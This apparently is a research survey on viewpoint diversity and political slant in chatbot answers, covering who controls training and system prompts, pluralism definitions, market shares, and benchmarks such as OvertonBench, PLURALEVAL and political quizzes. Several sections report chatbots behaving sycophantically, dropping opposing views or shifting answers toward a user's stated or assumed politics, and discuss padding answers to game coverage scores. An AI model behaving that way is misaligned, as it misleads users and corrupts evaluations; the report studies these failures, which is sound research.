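# Viewpoint diversity in chatbot answers when a few firms and individuals control the models

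## How a chatbot comes to state a view, and who controls each step

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known one, ChatGPT, was released in November 2022 by OpenAI, an American company. Like Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and China's DeepSeek, it runs on a large language model, a system trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. When someone asks a chatbot a question that has no agreed answer, the views in the reply depend partly on decisions by the provider, the company that trains the model or offers it to the public. A handful of providers make these decisions for more than a billion people.

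A chatbot that misstates whether Dutch law lets doctors help terminally ill patients to die has made an error, because the answer is a settled fact. But informed people disagree about whether the law should allow it, either because they hold different values or because the evidence is inconclusive, for example on whether patients come under pressure. This makes it a contested topic. A viewpoint is a position on a contested topic that an identifiable group of people holds. On assisted dying, some people put the patient's own choice first, many religious believers hold that nobody may take a life, many disability campaigners fear for people whom others see as a burden, and some doctors would accept the practice but don't want to take part in it. The Overton window, a term from political science, is the set of answers that count as reasonable in a given society. On assisted dying, it is wider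 in some countries than in others.

Suppose a user asks the question and gets three paragraphs that lean slightly toward legalisation. The lean could have entered at any of six points.

### From the training text to the screen

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The provider trains the model to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web. If most of the text about assisted dying is favourable, the model becomes more likely to produce favourable words on the subject. The provider's engineers choose which sites to collect and which to throw out, but they did not write the sites, so much of the result is nobody's decision. Changing it requires a new training run, which takes months. Outsiders seldom see a full list of the sources.

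A pretrained model will continue an essay against assisted dying about as readily as one in favour. Fine-tuning turns it into a chatbot with settled habits. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters rank answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the provider trains the chatbot to give answers the second model scores highly. If the raters, or the guidelines they work under, prefer a careful survey of the arguments to a firm yes, the chatbot becomes more likely to give surveys. Peter (2025), in *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*, treats this as the critical step, which determines which parts of the training text a chatbot will reproduce and which it will withhold. A provider can repeat it in days or weeks. Some providers publish the written rules they use for this step, but they almost always keep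 the ratings private.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, usually unseen by the user, that the model receives before each conversation. Adding one sentence that tells the model to take no side on proposed laws could change its answer on assisted dying for every user. Anyone with permission to edit the prompt can make or reverse such a change in minutes. A company that builds its own product on another company's model normally writes a system prompt too, which adds a second decision-maker. A few providers publish their system prompts, but outsiders cannot easily confirm that the published text is the one in use.

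Many chatbots also search the web and write from what they find, so a reply may depend on whether the search brings up a medical association, a campaign group or a bishops' conference. The provider controls the search and can favour or exclude sites at any time, while publishers can block the search or shape their pages to suit it. When a reply includes links, this is the easiest stage for a user to check. *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), by the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb, reports that citations appeared for about 6.8 percent of American ChatGPT prompts in May 2026, up from 1.6 percent eleven months earlier.

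Filters are separate programs that check the question or the draft answer and block what they flag. A filter that the provider built to catch talk of suicide might cut off a conversation about assisted dying, although nobody meant to take a side on whether it should be legal. The provider can adjust the filter quickly, but the user sees only a refusal.

The last step is memory, the stored notes on a user from earlier conversations. A user who has mentioned going to Mass may get a different reply than one who has mentioned a dying parent. Users can usually switch memory off, but the provider decides how the notes affect an answer. Memory also makes chatbots harder to study, because a tester with a blank account does not see what a user of three years sees.

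The later stages are quicker to change. Altering the training text takes a large team and a long time, whereas one employee can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon.

### Three meanings of pluralism

To judge whether these stages narrow the range of views, we first need to define a wide range. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives three definitions. It first separates correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if people can verify it conclusively or an overwhelming majority accepts it, and reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive or significant parts of the population agree with it. The Overton window *W(x)* is the set of all reasonable answers to a question *x*.

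Overton pluralism requires a single response to contain every answer in the window *W(x)*. On assisted dying, a reply that set out the case from patient choice, the religious objection, the worry about disabled people and the position of reluctant doctors would come close. A reply that argued only from patient choice would fail, however good the argument, and so would one that added a position from outside the window. To find the window, Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers and keeping those above some minimum level of support. A minimum of 20 percent would exclude a small religious minority's position, while lowering it to 2 percent would bring that position back along with many others. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that a badly drawn window can create false balance by giving a weak claim equal standing, and they propose stating how much support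 each answer has.

Steerable pluralism requires a model to faithfully reflect a particular perspective when asked, such as that of a philosophical school or a national culture. A user who asks for the Catholic view of assisted dying should get reasoning that a Catholic theologian would recognise. Broadly defined perspectives can lead to stereotyped answers, and someone still has to decide which perspectives the model may take on.

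Under distributional pluralism, a model should be as likely to give any answer as a member of a stated population is. If 60 percent of a country's adults favour legalisation, 30 percent oppose it and 10 percent are unsure, then a model asked 100 separate times should favour it about 60 times, oppose it about 30 times and be unsure about 10 times. This is a natural standard for a model that stands in for survey respondents. It is less natural for a chatbot with users everywhere, because no population is the obvious target and because the chatbot would often express harmful opinions if they were common.

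### Four places to look for diversity

Each of these definitions describes a single model. A public that uses several models can encounter a variety of views in four places: within one answer, across repeated answers to the same question, across users, and across rival products. Overton pluralism concerns variety within one answer, and distributional pluralism concerns variety across repeated answers. Steerable pluralism contributes to variety across users, provided that they ask for different things or the chatbot's memory supplies their preferences. None of the three definitions covers variety across rival products.

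Increasing one kind of viewpoint diversity can reduce another. Suppose a provider retrains its chatbot so that every reply on assisted dying sets out the same four viewpoints. Each answer now contains four viewpoints instead of one, but repeated answers no longer differ, and the 60-30-10 division of opinion is lost from the output. If all its rivals do the same, the products no longer differ from each other either. Personalisation has the opposite effect. A chatbot that gives a churchgoer the religious case and a secular user the case based on personal choice offers more variety across its users, but each user sees fewer viewpoints. Similarly, if three owners each imposed their own view, the market would be diverse but each product would be one-sided.

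These examples follow from the definitions, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict. They compared pretrained models with fine-tuned versions on survey questions and found that nearly all the fine-tuned versions matched the spread of human answers less well. They did not test Overton pluralism, meaning whether the fine-tuned models had become better at setting out several views in one reply.

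### How few products, and by which count

Differences between rival products help viewpoint diversity only if people's use is spread among those products. Published user counts differ widely, and the largest come from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) says that a month later Alphabet, Google's parent, reported more than 1 billion monthly users for the Gemini app. A monthly count includes people who don't use a product every week, so the gap between the two companies is wider than these totals suggest. Outside estimates can also be lower than company figures. Google's chief executive had announced more than 750 million Gemini users by February, as Fortune (2026) reported, but the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated 662 million at the end of May, compared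 with 1.1 billion for ChatGPT and 245 million for Claude.

Market shares depend even more on what is counted. Digital Today (2026) reported Sensor Tower's shares, which are consistent with its counts of monthly users. Similarweb counts website visits. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate by the firm Graphite that combines website and app sessions for six chatbots. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) counts clicks from chatbots to other sites.

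| Unit of the count | Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | Digital Today |
| Website visits | May | about 53% | 27–28% | near 9% | Similarweb |
| Website and app sessions, six chatbots | September | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | EconoTimes |
| Clicks through to other websites | April | 76.85% | 9% | 2.66% | Statcounter |

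Apps probably explain much of the gap between 53 and 81 percent, since Similarweb's web traffic figures leave them out, as Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* points out. The gap doesn't come from using different panels of users, because Graphite also worked from Similarweb's data. People also use ChatGPT more heavily. In Epoch AI's figures, its users spent 17 minutes a day in the app in November, compared with about 11 for Gemini's. OpenAI claimed early in 2026 that people spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in all other AI apps combined, which would be 80 percent of the total. That is close to Graphite's figure, though OpenAI has every reason to pick a flattering measure. ChatGPT's share of web visits has not declined steadily. Similarweb put it at 76 percent in June 2025, and it was back up to 56.4 percent by the October figure in Qué!'s *El mapa de la IA cambia en un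 año* (2026).

The estimated range of views people meet depends a lot on whether we count sessions or users. On Graphite's count, two sessions picked at random would both be ChatGPT sessions about two times in three (0.81 squared is 0.66). The same calculation with Sensor Tower's user shares gives about one time in five. Sessions are probably the better guide, since a chatbot's slant reaches people each time they ask it something.

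The market share of Grok, the chatbot most closely tied to one owner, is the hardest to estimate. Fortune reported a 15.2 percent share on one count of app use in February, up from 1.6 percent a year earlier. Sensor Tower put it below 5 percent in May, and Statcounter cannot count it because Grok does not pass on the data that identifies a click's origin. The four counts in the table also omit the AI summaries above Google's search results, where people can read a good deal of Gemini's output without opening a chatbot. According to Similarweb, these summaries appear on more than 43 percent of American searches.

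New providers could widen the field, but the cost keeps most of them out. Companies rarely publish what they spend to train a leading model. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, an essay on AI as a centralising technology, says that only the largest companies and nation-states have the computing infrastructure to do it. Older models now run on a single workstation, but the essay distinguishes running a model from training one. The remaining firms train on overlapping text and hire from the same few thousand researchers, who move between them. Their products could therefore end up alike without anyone planning it.

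The essay also considers the objection that billions of people use these few systems for different ends and can get the best case for almost any position by asking. It replies that centralised production can still yield varied output, as the printing press did when it produced books with opposing views under a few gatekeepers. In the terms used here, steerable pluralism can be high while a handful of firms still set the answer people get when they ask for no particular viewpoint.

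Peter is more hopeful about the barrier because fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch. Soon after DeepSeek's release, the American company Perplexity retrained the model to remove its censorship. But Peter concedes that reaching a mass audience with such a version requires expensive infrastructure.

### A firm, its owner, a government

"The provider decides" can mean that a firm, one person or a state decides. A firm decides through its ordinary process, in which policy staff write rules and managers approve them. Meta, for instance, announced in 2025 that its openly available model would accommodate American conservative views more than earlier versions had. One person decides when an owner can overrule that process, or when employees act on what they think the owner wants. This may have happened with Grok, which reportedly consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering some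 controversial questions, though Peter leaves open whether anyone intended it. A state decides when it uses law, licensing, purchasing or threats to influence the firm. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly follows Chinese censorship guidelines.

Some observers read Meta's announcement as an effort by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to please the American administration. On that reading, it was a company policy, one man's choice and a response to government all at once. In such cases it helps to ask who could have refused and what they would have risked. An engineer may lose a job for defying an owner, and a company may lose its market for defying a state. Concentration also makes state control easier. Peter recalls that England's licensing of printers led to a near-monopoly for one London guild, and that this control lasted almost two centuries.

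Controlling a step doesn't guarantee the intended result. Peter takes repeated racist outbursts and security failures in commercial chatbots as evidence that companies have only limited control over what their models produce. The slight lean toward legalisation in the reply on assisted dying could come from an owner's instruction, the raters' habits or the mix of essays that people happened to put on the web, and the reply would read the same in each case.

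## Measuring how many viewpoints an answer covers

A reply on assisted dying that leans slightly toward legalisation may include all four of the viewpoints described earlier, or only one. Few answers achieve full Overton pluralism, so researchers need to measure how close an answer comes. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test called OvertonBench by asking people whether they could find their own opinion in a chatbot's answer.

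### How OvertonBench works

The researchers recruited 1,208 English-speaking Americans through Prolific, a paid survey website, and aimed for a group that resembled the country in age, gender, ethnicity and party. They used 60 questions. Fifteen cover political subjects such as gun control, tariffs and trans rights, and come from a study of political slant by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. The other 45, such as "Do you believe in God?" and "Should children look after parents in their old age?", come from PRISM, a collection of questions that people around the world wrote for chatbots.

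Each participant received three questions. For each question, they wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters. They read the answers of eight models in random order and rated how well each one represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). Then they voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants. The model answers received 28,992 ratings, from about 60 people per question.

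A program identifies viewpoints from participants' votes by grouping people who agree and disagree with the same statements. Its method is adapted from Polis, a tool for large online consultations. For each question, it chooses the number of groups that makes them most distinct. The political questions produced 9.6 groups on average and the others 7.1. When the researchers checked the groups, they found that participants approved 85 percent of the statements from their own group and 49 percent of those from other groups, so the groups differ but overlap a good deal.

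A viewpoint counts as covered when the people in its group give the answer an average rating of at least 4, which means "mostly represented". The coverage of model *M* on question *x* is then a simple fraction:

coverage(*M*, *x*) = viewpoints in *W(x)* that the answer covers ÷ all viewpoints in *W(x)*

Here *W(x)* is the Overton window, as before. The OvertonScore is the average coverage over all *n* questions:

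OvertonScore(*M*) = [coverage(*M*, *x*₁) + … + coverage(*M*, *x*ₙ)] ÷ *n*

Both formulas give a viewpoint with two supporters the same weight as one with forty. The weighted score instead adds up the share of participants who hold each covered viewpoint, so leaving out a rare opinion lowers the score less than leaving out a common one.

The gun-control question shows how coverage and weighted coverage differ. Participants fell into six groups. About 61 percent wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5 percent wanted some regulation while affirming the right to bear arms. OpenAI's o4-mini satisfied only these two groups, so its coverage was 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage was 0.61 + 0.05, or about 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six viewpoints.

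### What the eight models scored

The average OvertonScore was 0.39 and the average weighted score was 0.48, both out of a maximum of 1. A hypothetical model that covered exactly one viewpoint on every question would have an OvertonScore of 0.169, so the real models averaged a little more than twice that. A model that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have a weighted score of 0.524, which only DeepSeek V3 beat. The other seven models often failed to satisfy even the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings may vary more in large groups, because people who share a position can disagree about whether an answer expresses it, and that this makes an average rating of 4 harder to reach.

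| Model | All 60 questions | All 60, weighted | 15 political questions | 45 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
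| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The models' scores on the full set of questions were hard to distinguish, and only Google's Gemma 3 differed reliably from the average on the unweighted score. Every model had lower coverage on political questions, and the ranking changed with the subject. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the others, while o4-mini came first on politics and second to last on the rest. In an earlier pilot by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with 100 people and 30 political questions, o4-mini also came first.

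The researchers also pooled the models, counting a viewpoint as covered if at least one of the eight answers satisfied its group. The pooled score was 0.687, or 0.768 when weighted. Nearly a third of the viewpoints were missing from all eight answers, which limits what a user could gain by asking a rival chatbot.

These models date from early 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. The only newer OvertonScores, for three models released later that year, come from an LLM judge.

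Some of the shortfall comes from how the test divides opinion. On gay conversion therapy, the program found 13 viewpoints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only two, for a coverage of 0.15, but 82 percent of the participants held those two. With about 60 people per question, the other 11 viewpoints average roughly one person each. The program could treat a single participant as a group, and missing that person's viewpoint lowers a model's score as much as missing the majority's. The weighted score corrects for this, but small minorities barely affect it.

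The absolute scores also depend on the cutoff of 4. When the researchers lowered it in steps to 3.6, the same three models stayed on top. But a lower cutoff can only raise the scores or leave them unchanged, so 0.39 is best read as a score under a fairly strict rule. It doesn't mean that chatbots leave 61 percent of opinions unmentioned, because an answer may mention a group's position too briefly to satisfy its members or in a way they don't recognise.

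### Does a neutral answer leave more out?

Seven of the eight models also appear in the study by Westwood and colleagues, in which readers compared pairs of answers for political slant. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared those slant ratings with viewpoint coverage on the 15 questions the studies share. Models that readers judged less slanted tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. The model o4-mini fits this pattern best, with the second-highest slant and the highest coverage.

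Such a pattern could plausibly arise because an answer that states only one bland centrist position can seem neutral, while one that puts several positions forcefully may seem biased, particularly to a reader who dislikes one of them.

But the correlation of −0.41 is based on only seven models, and its usual 95 percent interval runs from about −0.89 to +0.50. That range is consistent with a strong trade-off, no relationship, or a moderate tendency for neutral models to cover more viewpoints. Two other measures, which use only the order of the models, give weaker figures of −0.32 and −0.24. One or two unusual models may account for much of the result.

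Later papers have sometimes overstated what this correlation shows. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites it as "proving" that pluralism is more than safe, centrist output, but that follows from the definitions alone, since a centrist answer can still cover only one viewpoint. It would be useful to know whether a provider that trains its chatbot to seem neutral also narrows its coverage as a side effect, but seven models are too few to settle this.

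### Viewpoints taken from online discussions

OvertonBench relies on paid participants, and its questions include no information about who is asking. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) looked for viewpoints in existing discussions. Their dataset contains about 1,200 Reddit threads from communities that discuss economics, politics and personal disputes.

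PLURALEVAL splits each comment from a crowd into single claims, groups the claims that make the same point and writes a summary of each group. A language model then checks which summaries a chatbot's answer expresses. The answer's coverage is the share of groups it expresses. The method also calculates how much of the answer matches something the crowd wrote.

The main finding is that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, reduced coverage. When the researchers added the user's belief to the question, the models left out opposing views. A stated belief also affected how the models judged what other people think. In one test, GPT-4.1 had to say which of two opinions had received more votes on Reddit. It was right 77.4 percent of the time when the question was neutral and 71.2 percent when the user had stated a belief.

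A score for neutral questions may overstate the range of views that people with strong opinions see. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues more broadly that tests of pluralism usually check whether all the views appear somewhere in a model's output. A model could pass such a test while giving each user, including those with minority views, little beyond that user's own opinion.

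One of the paper's peer reviewers pointed out that PLURALEVAL's coverage test combines several answers to the same question, whereas a user normally reads one. Another asked whether the matching was reliable. Mundada and colleagues replied that in a check of 100 pairs, the language model doing the matching agreed with human raters 80 percent of the time. In most of the errors, it accepted a related but different opinion as a match, so the coverage figures are probably too high. The researchers argue that comparisons still hold because this leniency applies to every model tested. That is reasonable for the drop after a user states a belief, since the same matcher scored both conditions.

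The reviewers also wanted evidence that people perceive high-scoring answers as more pluralistic. The researchers replied that raters would first have to know every viewpoint in the discussion. OvertonBench avoids this problem by asking each participant only about their own viewpoint.

### Why padding should not pay

A chatbot could raise its coverage by listing every position it can generate, including some that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works on the subject, therefore pair coverage with a second quantity, validity:

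coverage = views in the answer that people support ÷ all views that people support

validity = views in the answer that people support ÷ all views in the answer

If the four viewpoints on assisted dying are the full set, an answer that gives three of them and nothing else has a coverage of 0.75 and a validity of 1. If a provider pads the answer to include all four viewpoints and four invented ones, coverage rises to 1 but validity drops to 0.5. The scorer also has to remove duplicates, or a chatbot could state one popular position in five ways and get credit for each.

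PLURALEVAL calculates both quantities, calling them recall and precision, terms from search engine research. OvertonBench calculates only coverage. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that the OvertonScore always improves when an answer includes more perspectives, even though one group's perspective may lower another group's approval and long answers are harder to read. The objection applies more to the formula than to the experiment, because OvertonBench's participants rated whole answers and could give a low rating if their opinion was buried in a long list.

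Most of a model's texts can fall within the range of human responses yet cover little of it. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* describes a method that turns each text into a point in a mathematical space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The method draws a boundary around the human responses, then measures how often a model's texts fall inside it (validity) and how much of the human range they cover (coverage). Models covered much less than a comparison set of human texts did. Their texts clustered among the most typical responses, and the gaps were mostly near the edges of the human range.

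Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, found something similar in book reviews. Some models and prompts covered nearly the full range of topics that human reviewers discuss, but the less common topics came up too rarely. Both studies combined many separate texts, so they describe the range a model produces over hundreds of attempts, which is usually wider than what one reader sees.

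### How prominently each argument appears

An answer can mention every argument and still favour one side, for example by giving three paragraphs to the case for assisted dying and a single clause to the case against it. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) define salience as the distribution of emphasis among arguments and measure it in eight models, most of them newer than those in OvertonBench.

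The researchers began with an existing list of 243 arguments that a professional debater had written for 28 debate topics. They asked each model to answer each question at several lengths, from 50 words to no limit, and collected 6,645 answers. An LLM judge decided whether each answer asserted an argument, raised it only to reject it, or left it out.

Coverage is the share of listed arguments that an answer asserts. Coverage rose with answer length, but even with a limit of 1,000 words, no model averaged more than 58.4 percent. The models didn't use the full 1,000 words. Grok 4 averaged 280 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 881, so part of the difference in coverage between models comes from length.

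To measure emphasis, the researchers looked at which arguments the model kept when limited to 50 words, which argument it put first and how many words it gave each one. When a phrase served two arguments, as in a claim that uniforms reduce bullying and improve focus, they split the shared words equally. They also recorded whether the model dismissed an argument it mentioned. Asked whether to abolish capital punishment, Grok 4 gave arguments from both sides, but it brought up two of the arguments for abolition only to reject them. Simply counting the arguments it mentioned would have made that answer look more balanced than it was.

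All eight models gave more emphasis to libertarian and left-wing arguments. On topics that set personal freedom against authority, answers opened with a libertarian argument 62.5 percent of the time on average. On economic topics, they opened with a left-wing argument 57.3 percent of the time. Answers that opened with an authoritarian argument rejected it 9.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent for libertarian openings. Every model also devoted more words to libertarian and left-wing arguments, after adjusting for small imbalances in the list of arguments. Only nine of the 28 topics had a clear left and right side, so the economic result rests on less evidence. The method also doesn't measure the quality of the arguments, so some of this lean could arise because one side's listed arguments were stronger.

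The viewpoints an answer covers, and how much it emphasizes each, are separate from the conclusion it reaches. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave models medical dilemmas and checked whether their explanations discussed values on both sides before making a recommendation. Coverage averaged 0.86, but the recommendations were highly consistent. A patient who asked again would probably have read about the same competing values and received the same advice.

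The medical study's 0.86 is not comparable with OvertonBench's 0.39. The medical study measured whether an answer mentioned values that favoured each of two choices, while OvertonBench measured whether the members of seven to ten groups felt represented. The larger number of groups explains little of the gap, because coverage within OvertonBench was only slightly lower on questions with more viewpoints (the correlation was −0.17). The stricter requirement probably matters more, because mentioning people's values is easier than making them feel represented.

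### Who decides which views count

Every coverage score needs a list of viewpoints. In OvertonBench the list comes from participants' votes, in PLURALEVAL from Reddit users, and in the salience study from a professional debater. Each source has gaps. Reddit's users, for instance, are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to that platform. If a provider generated the list with its own model, the test would miss every viewpoint the model tends to omit, and the provider could publish a high score in good faith.

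The list of answers also depends on which questions are asked. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) observes that studies of Overton pluralism do not discuss which topics fall inside or outside a model's window. A chatbot might cover gun control evenly when asked about it, yet never mention guns when a user asks what the important issues in an election are. None of the coverage scores described here would detect that omission.

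The false-balance objection is that a chatbot could earn a high coverage score by treating an established fact as one opinion among several. If a tenth of the public believes that vaccines cause autism, a fully pluralistic answer might seem to have to include that view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues deal with this mainly by leaving out both questions that test factual knowledge and political questions on which nearly everyone in the pilot agreed. They also adopt Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer, under which wide support alone can make an answer reasonable.

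This screening works better for choosing questions than for choosing answers. On a contested question about climate policy, some participants may hold their position because of a false belief about the climate. The grouping program uses only votes, so it counts such a group as a viewpoint like any other, and a model that corrects the error could get a lower coverage score. Validity doesn't solve the problem either, because it measures whether people support a view, and people support some false views. A scorer would have to check the factual claims separately, then judge whether the answer presents the underlying value, such as a worry about energy bills, without endorsing the error. Without that step, a provider that trains its chatbot to maximise coverage on all questions risks teaching it false balance.

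People around the world wrote OvertonBench's PRISM questions, but all the participants who judged the answers lived in the United States. The Overton window on gun control is different in Switzerland or Japan, and an answer that satisfies Americans may omit what most people there think. Wu and Bodhwani found four works on Overton pluralism that met their criteria, and none compared countries or subgroups within a country. OvertonBench's sample is also too small to cover minorities in the United States. About 60 people answered each question, so a religion followed by 1 percent of the population would have, on average, fewer than one member among them.

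### Language models as stand-ins for people

Repeating the human study for each new model would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge could predict the ratings on the 15 political questions. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written opinion and that person's ratings of other answers to the same question, then asked it to predict the rating of one more answer. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging the participant's other ratings gave an error of 0.70, so the judge added little to the human ratings it was given.

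The headline rank correlation between the judge's OvertonScores and the human ones is much better, at 0.88. But the researchers replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, so each comparison shared seven of its eight scores with the human ranking. This makes high agreement likely whatever scores the judge gives. If we rank all eight models by the judge's scores alone, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. It is this low mostly because the judge ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while the human ratings put it seventh. Without Claude, the correlation is about 0.68.

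*PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) suggests why judges go wrong. It gave language models passages that mixed several known opinions and asked how many there were. The models tended to count too many. They also misread concessions, in which a writer grants a point before arguing against it. A judge that makes these errors would credit an answer with viewpoints it mentions only in passing. Judges do better on narrower tasks. In the salience study, the judge had a separate category for dismissed arguments, and it agreed with two human annotators slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

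Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge as a first filter, then having people assess the models that pass. That seems reasonable, since three of the judge's top four models were also in the human raters' top four. The judge is a weaker basis for comparing finished products, but the newest OvertonScores depend on it. On the political questions, it gave Grok 4 a score of 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19. Its error on Claude was 0.10, several times the gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5.1, so only Gemini's low score stands out, and no human ratings have confirmed it.

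## Measuring which way answers lean politically

Coverage scores count viewpoints without recording who holds them. Two chatbots could get the same score for covering three of the four viewpoints on assisted dying, even if one left out the religious objection and the other left out the argument from patient choice. Slant, the degree to which answers favour one political side, therefore has to be measured separately. Researchers have used political quizzes, opinion surveys, readers' ratings and texts that models write on request. One company's models can look firmly left-wing on one test and nearly neutral on another.

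### Quizzes made for people

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz of 62 statements. People choose one of four degrees of agreement or disagreement, with no neutral option. Researchers give the statements to a model, turn its answers into numbers and average them. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models this way on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). All six scored on the left. Llama 4 Maverick was closest to the center at −0.42, GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between −1.18 and −1.10, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored −1.23.

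The researchers then added one sentence in which the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47, and five of the six models ended up right of centre, while GPT-4o stayed on the left at −0.50. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat had much less effect. On 500 survey questions that divide the two American parties, the average shift to the right was about eight times the shift to the left.

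Törnberg and Schimmel argue that even a quiz without an introduction is not neutral, because the model responds as if a certain kind of person were asking. When they had the models describe that person, 94 percent of the replies named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. When they asked the models which answer that person wanted to hear, the models picked the option Democrats prefer 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent when the person asking identified as progressive. If they are right, some of the measured lean is sycophancy toward the kind of person the model assumes is asking.

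The experiment shows clearly that quiz scores depend on who seems to be asking. It is less convincing evidence of where the left lean comes from. A model that starts near the left end of the scale has little room to move further left, whatever caused its lean, and a model asked what someone else wants to hear may repeat its own answer. The researchers also point out that the models with the strongest initial lean moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80), but there are only six models, and each shift is calculated from the starting score, so the two would tend to be correlated anyway.

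### Comparing models with the public

Survey questions let researchers compare a model with real people, whereas a quiz places it on a scale that the quiz's makers invented. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues gave nine models nearly 1,500 questions from the American Trends Panel, a Pew Research Center survey. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* explains that they compared each model's spread of answers with that of the American public and of 60 groups within it. The leading models of the time resembled educated liberals more than the public as a whole.

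Those models are long out of use, but Törnberg and Schimmel applied the same method to their six newer ones. For each of 1,540 Pew questions, they calculated how many of a model's answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to match the answers of Democrats or of Republicans. Each model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57 to 63 percent of the questions; an even split would be 50 percent. On the 293 questions with the widest gap between the parties, the range was 75 to 82 percent.

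These percentages show which party a model is closer to but not by how much, so a narrow lean on many questions can look like a strong one. The comparison also shares the quiz's main weakness, which is that the model has to choose from a list. On the 500 divisive questions, claiming to be a conservative Republican reduced the share of answers closer to Democrats from 70–77 percent to 14–43 percent. The result also depends on which population the model is compared with. A model to the left of Americans on health care might be in the middle in Sweden.

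### Asking readers

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, whose political questions OvertonBench later borrowed, asked Americans to judge which way each chatbot answer leaned. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed people pairs of answers without the models' names (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements by 10,007 people.

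On 18 of the 30 questions, readers thought nearly all the models leaned left. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in seven of the eight companies' models, and Republicans saw one in all eight. Readers rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted, four times as much as Google's. The second most left-leaning models came from xAI, which advertises its lack of bias. Models from Google and DeepSeek were on average indistinguishable from neutral.

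A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered a question about the death penalty by favoring abolition because execution denies people a second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers placed it on the left. When the researchers instructed a Google model to be neutral, its answer included strong arguments for both sides and the fact that American states disagree. Readers found such answers less biased and of higher quality.

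Ratings like these capture what users notice, but people respond to tone as well as content. The neutral answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", so a provider might improve its ratings by making its chatbot sound careful. Hall also accepts that readers may see an accurate answer as slanted and an inaccurate one as neutral. Surveys of this size cost too much to repeat for every new model, so the ratings cover products from early 2025.

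### What models write when asked for help

Many more people ask a chatbot to write something than to fill in a questionnaire. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) drew 212 political issues and 3,916 writing requests, such as one for a blog post, from 1.77 million opening messages in real conversations. They combined every issue with every request in neutral, positive and negative wordings, which gave 2.49 million prompts, and used 636,000 of them. Another language model then sorted each response into one of five categories, from wholly in favour to wholly against, or marked it as a refusal. Checked against 500 responses labelled by hand, it almost never confused the two sides, though it often confused responses wholly on one side with those mostly on that side.

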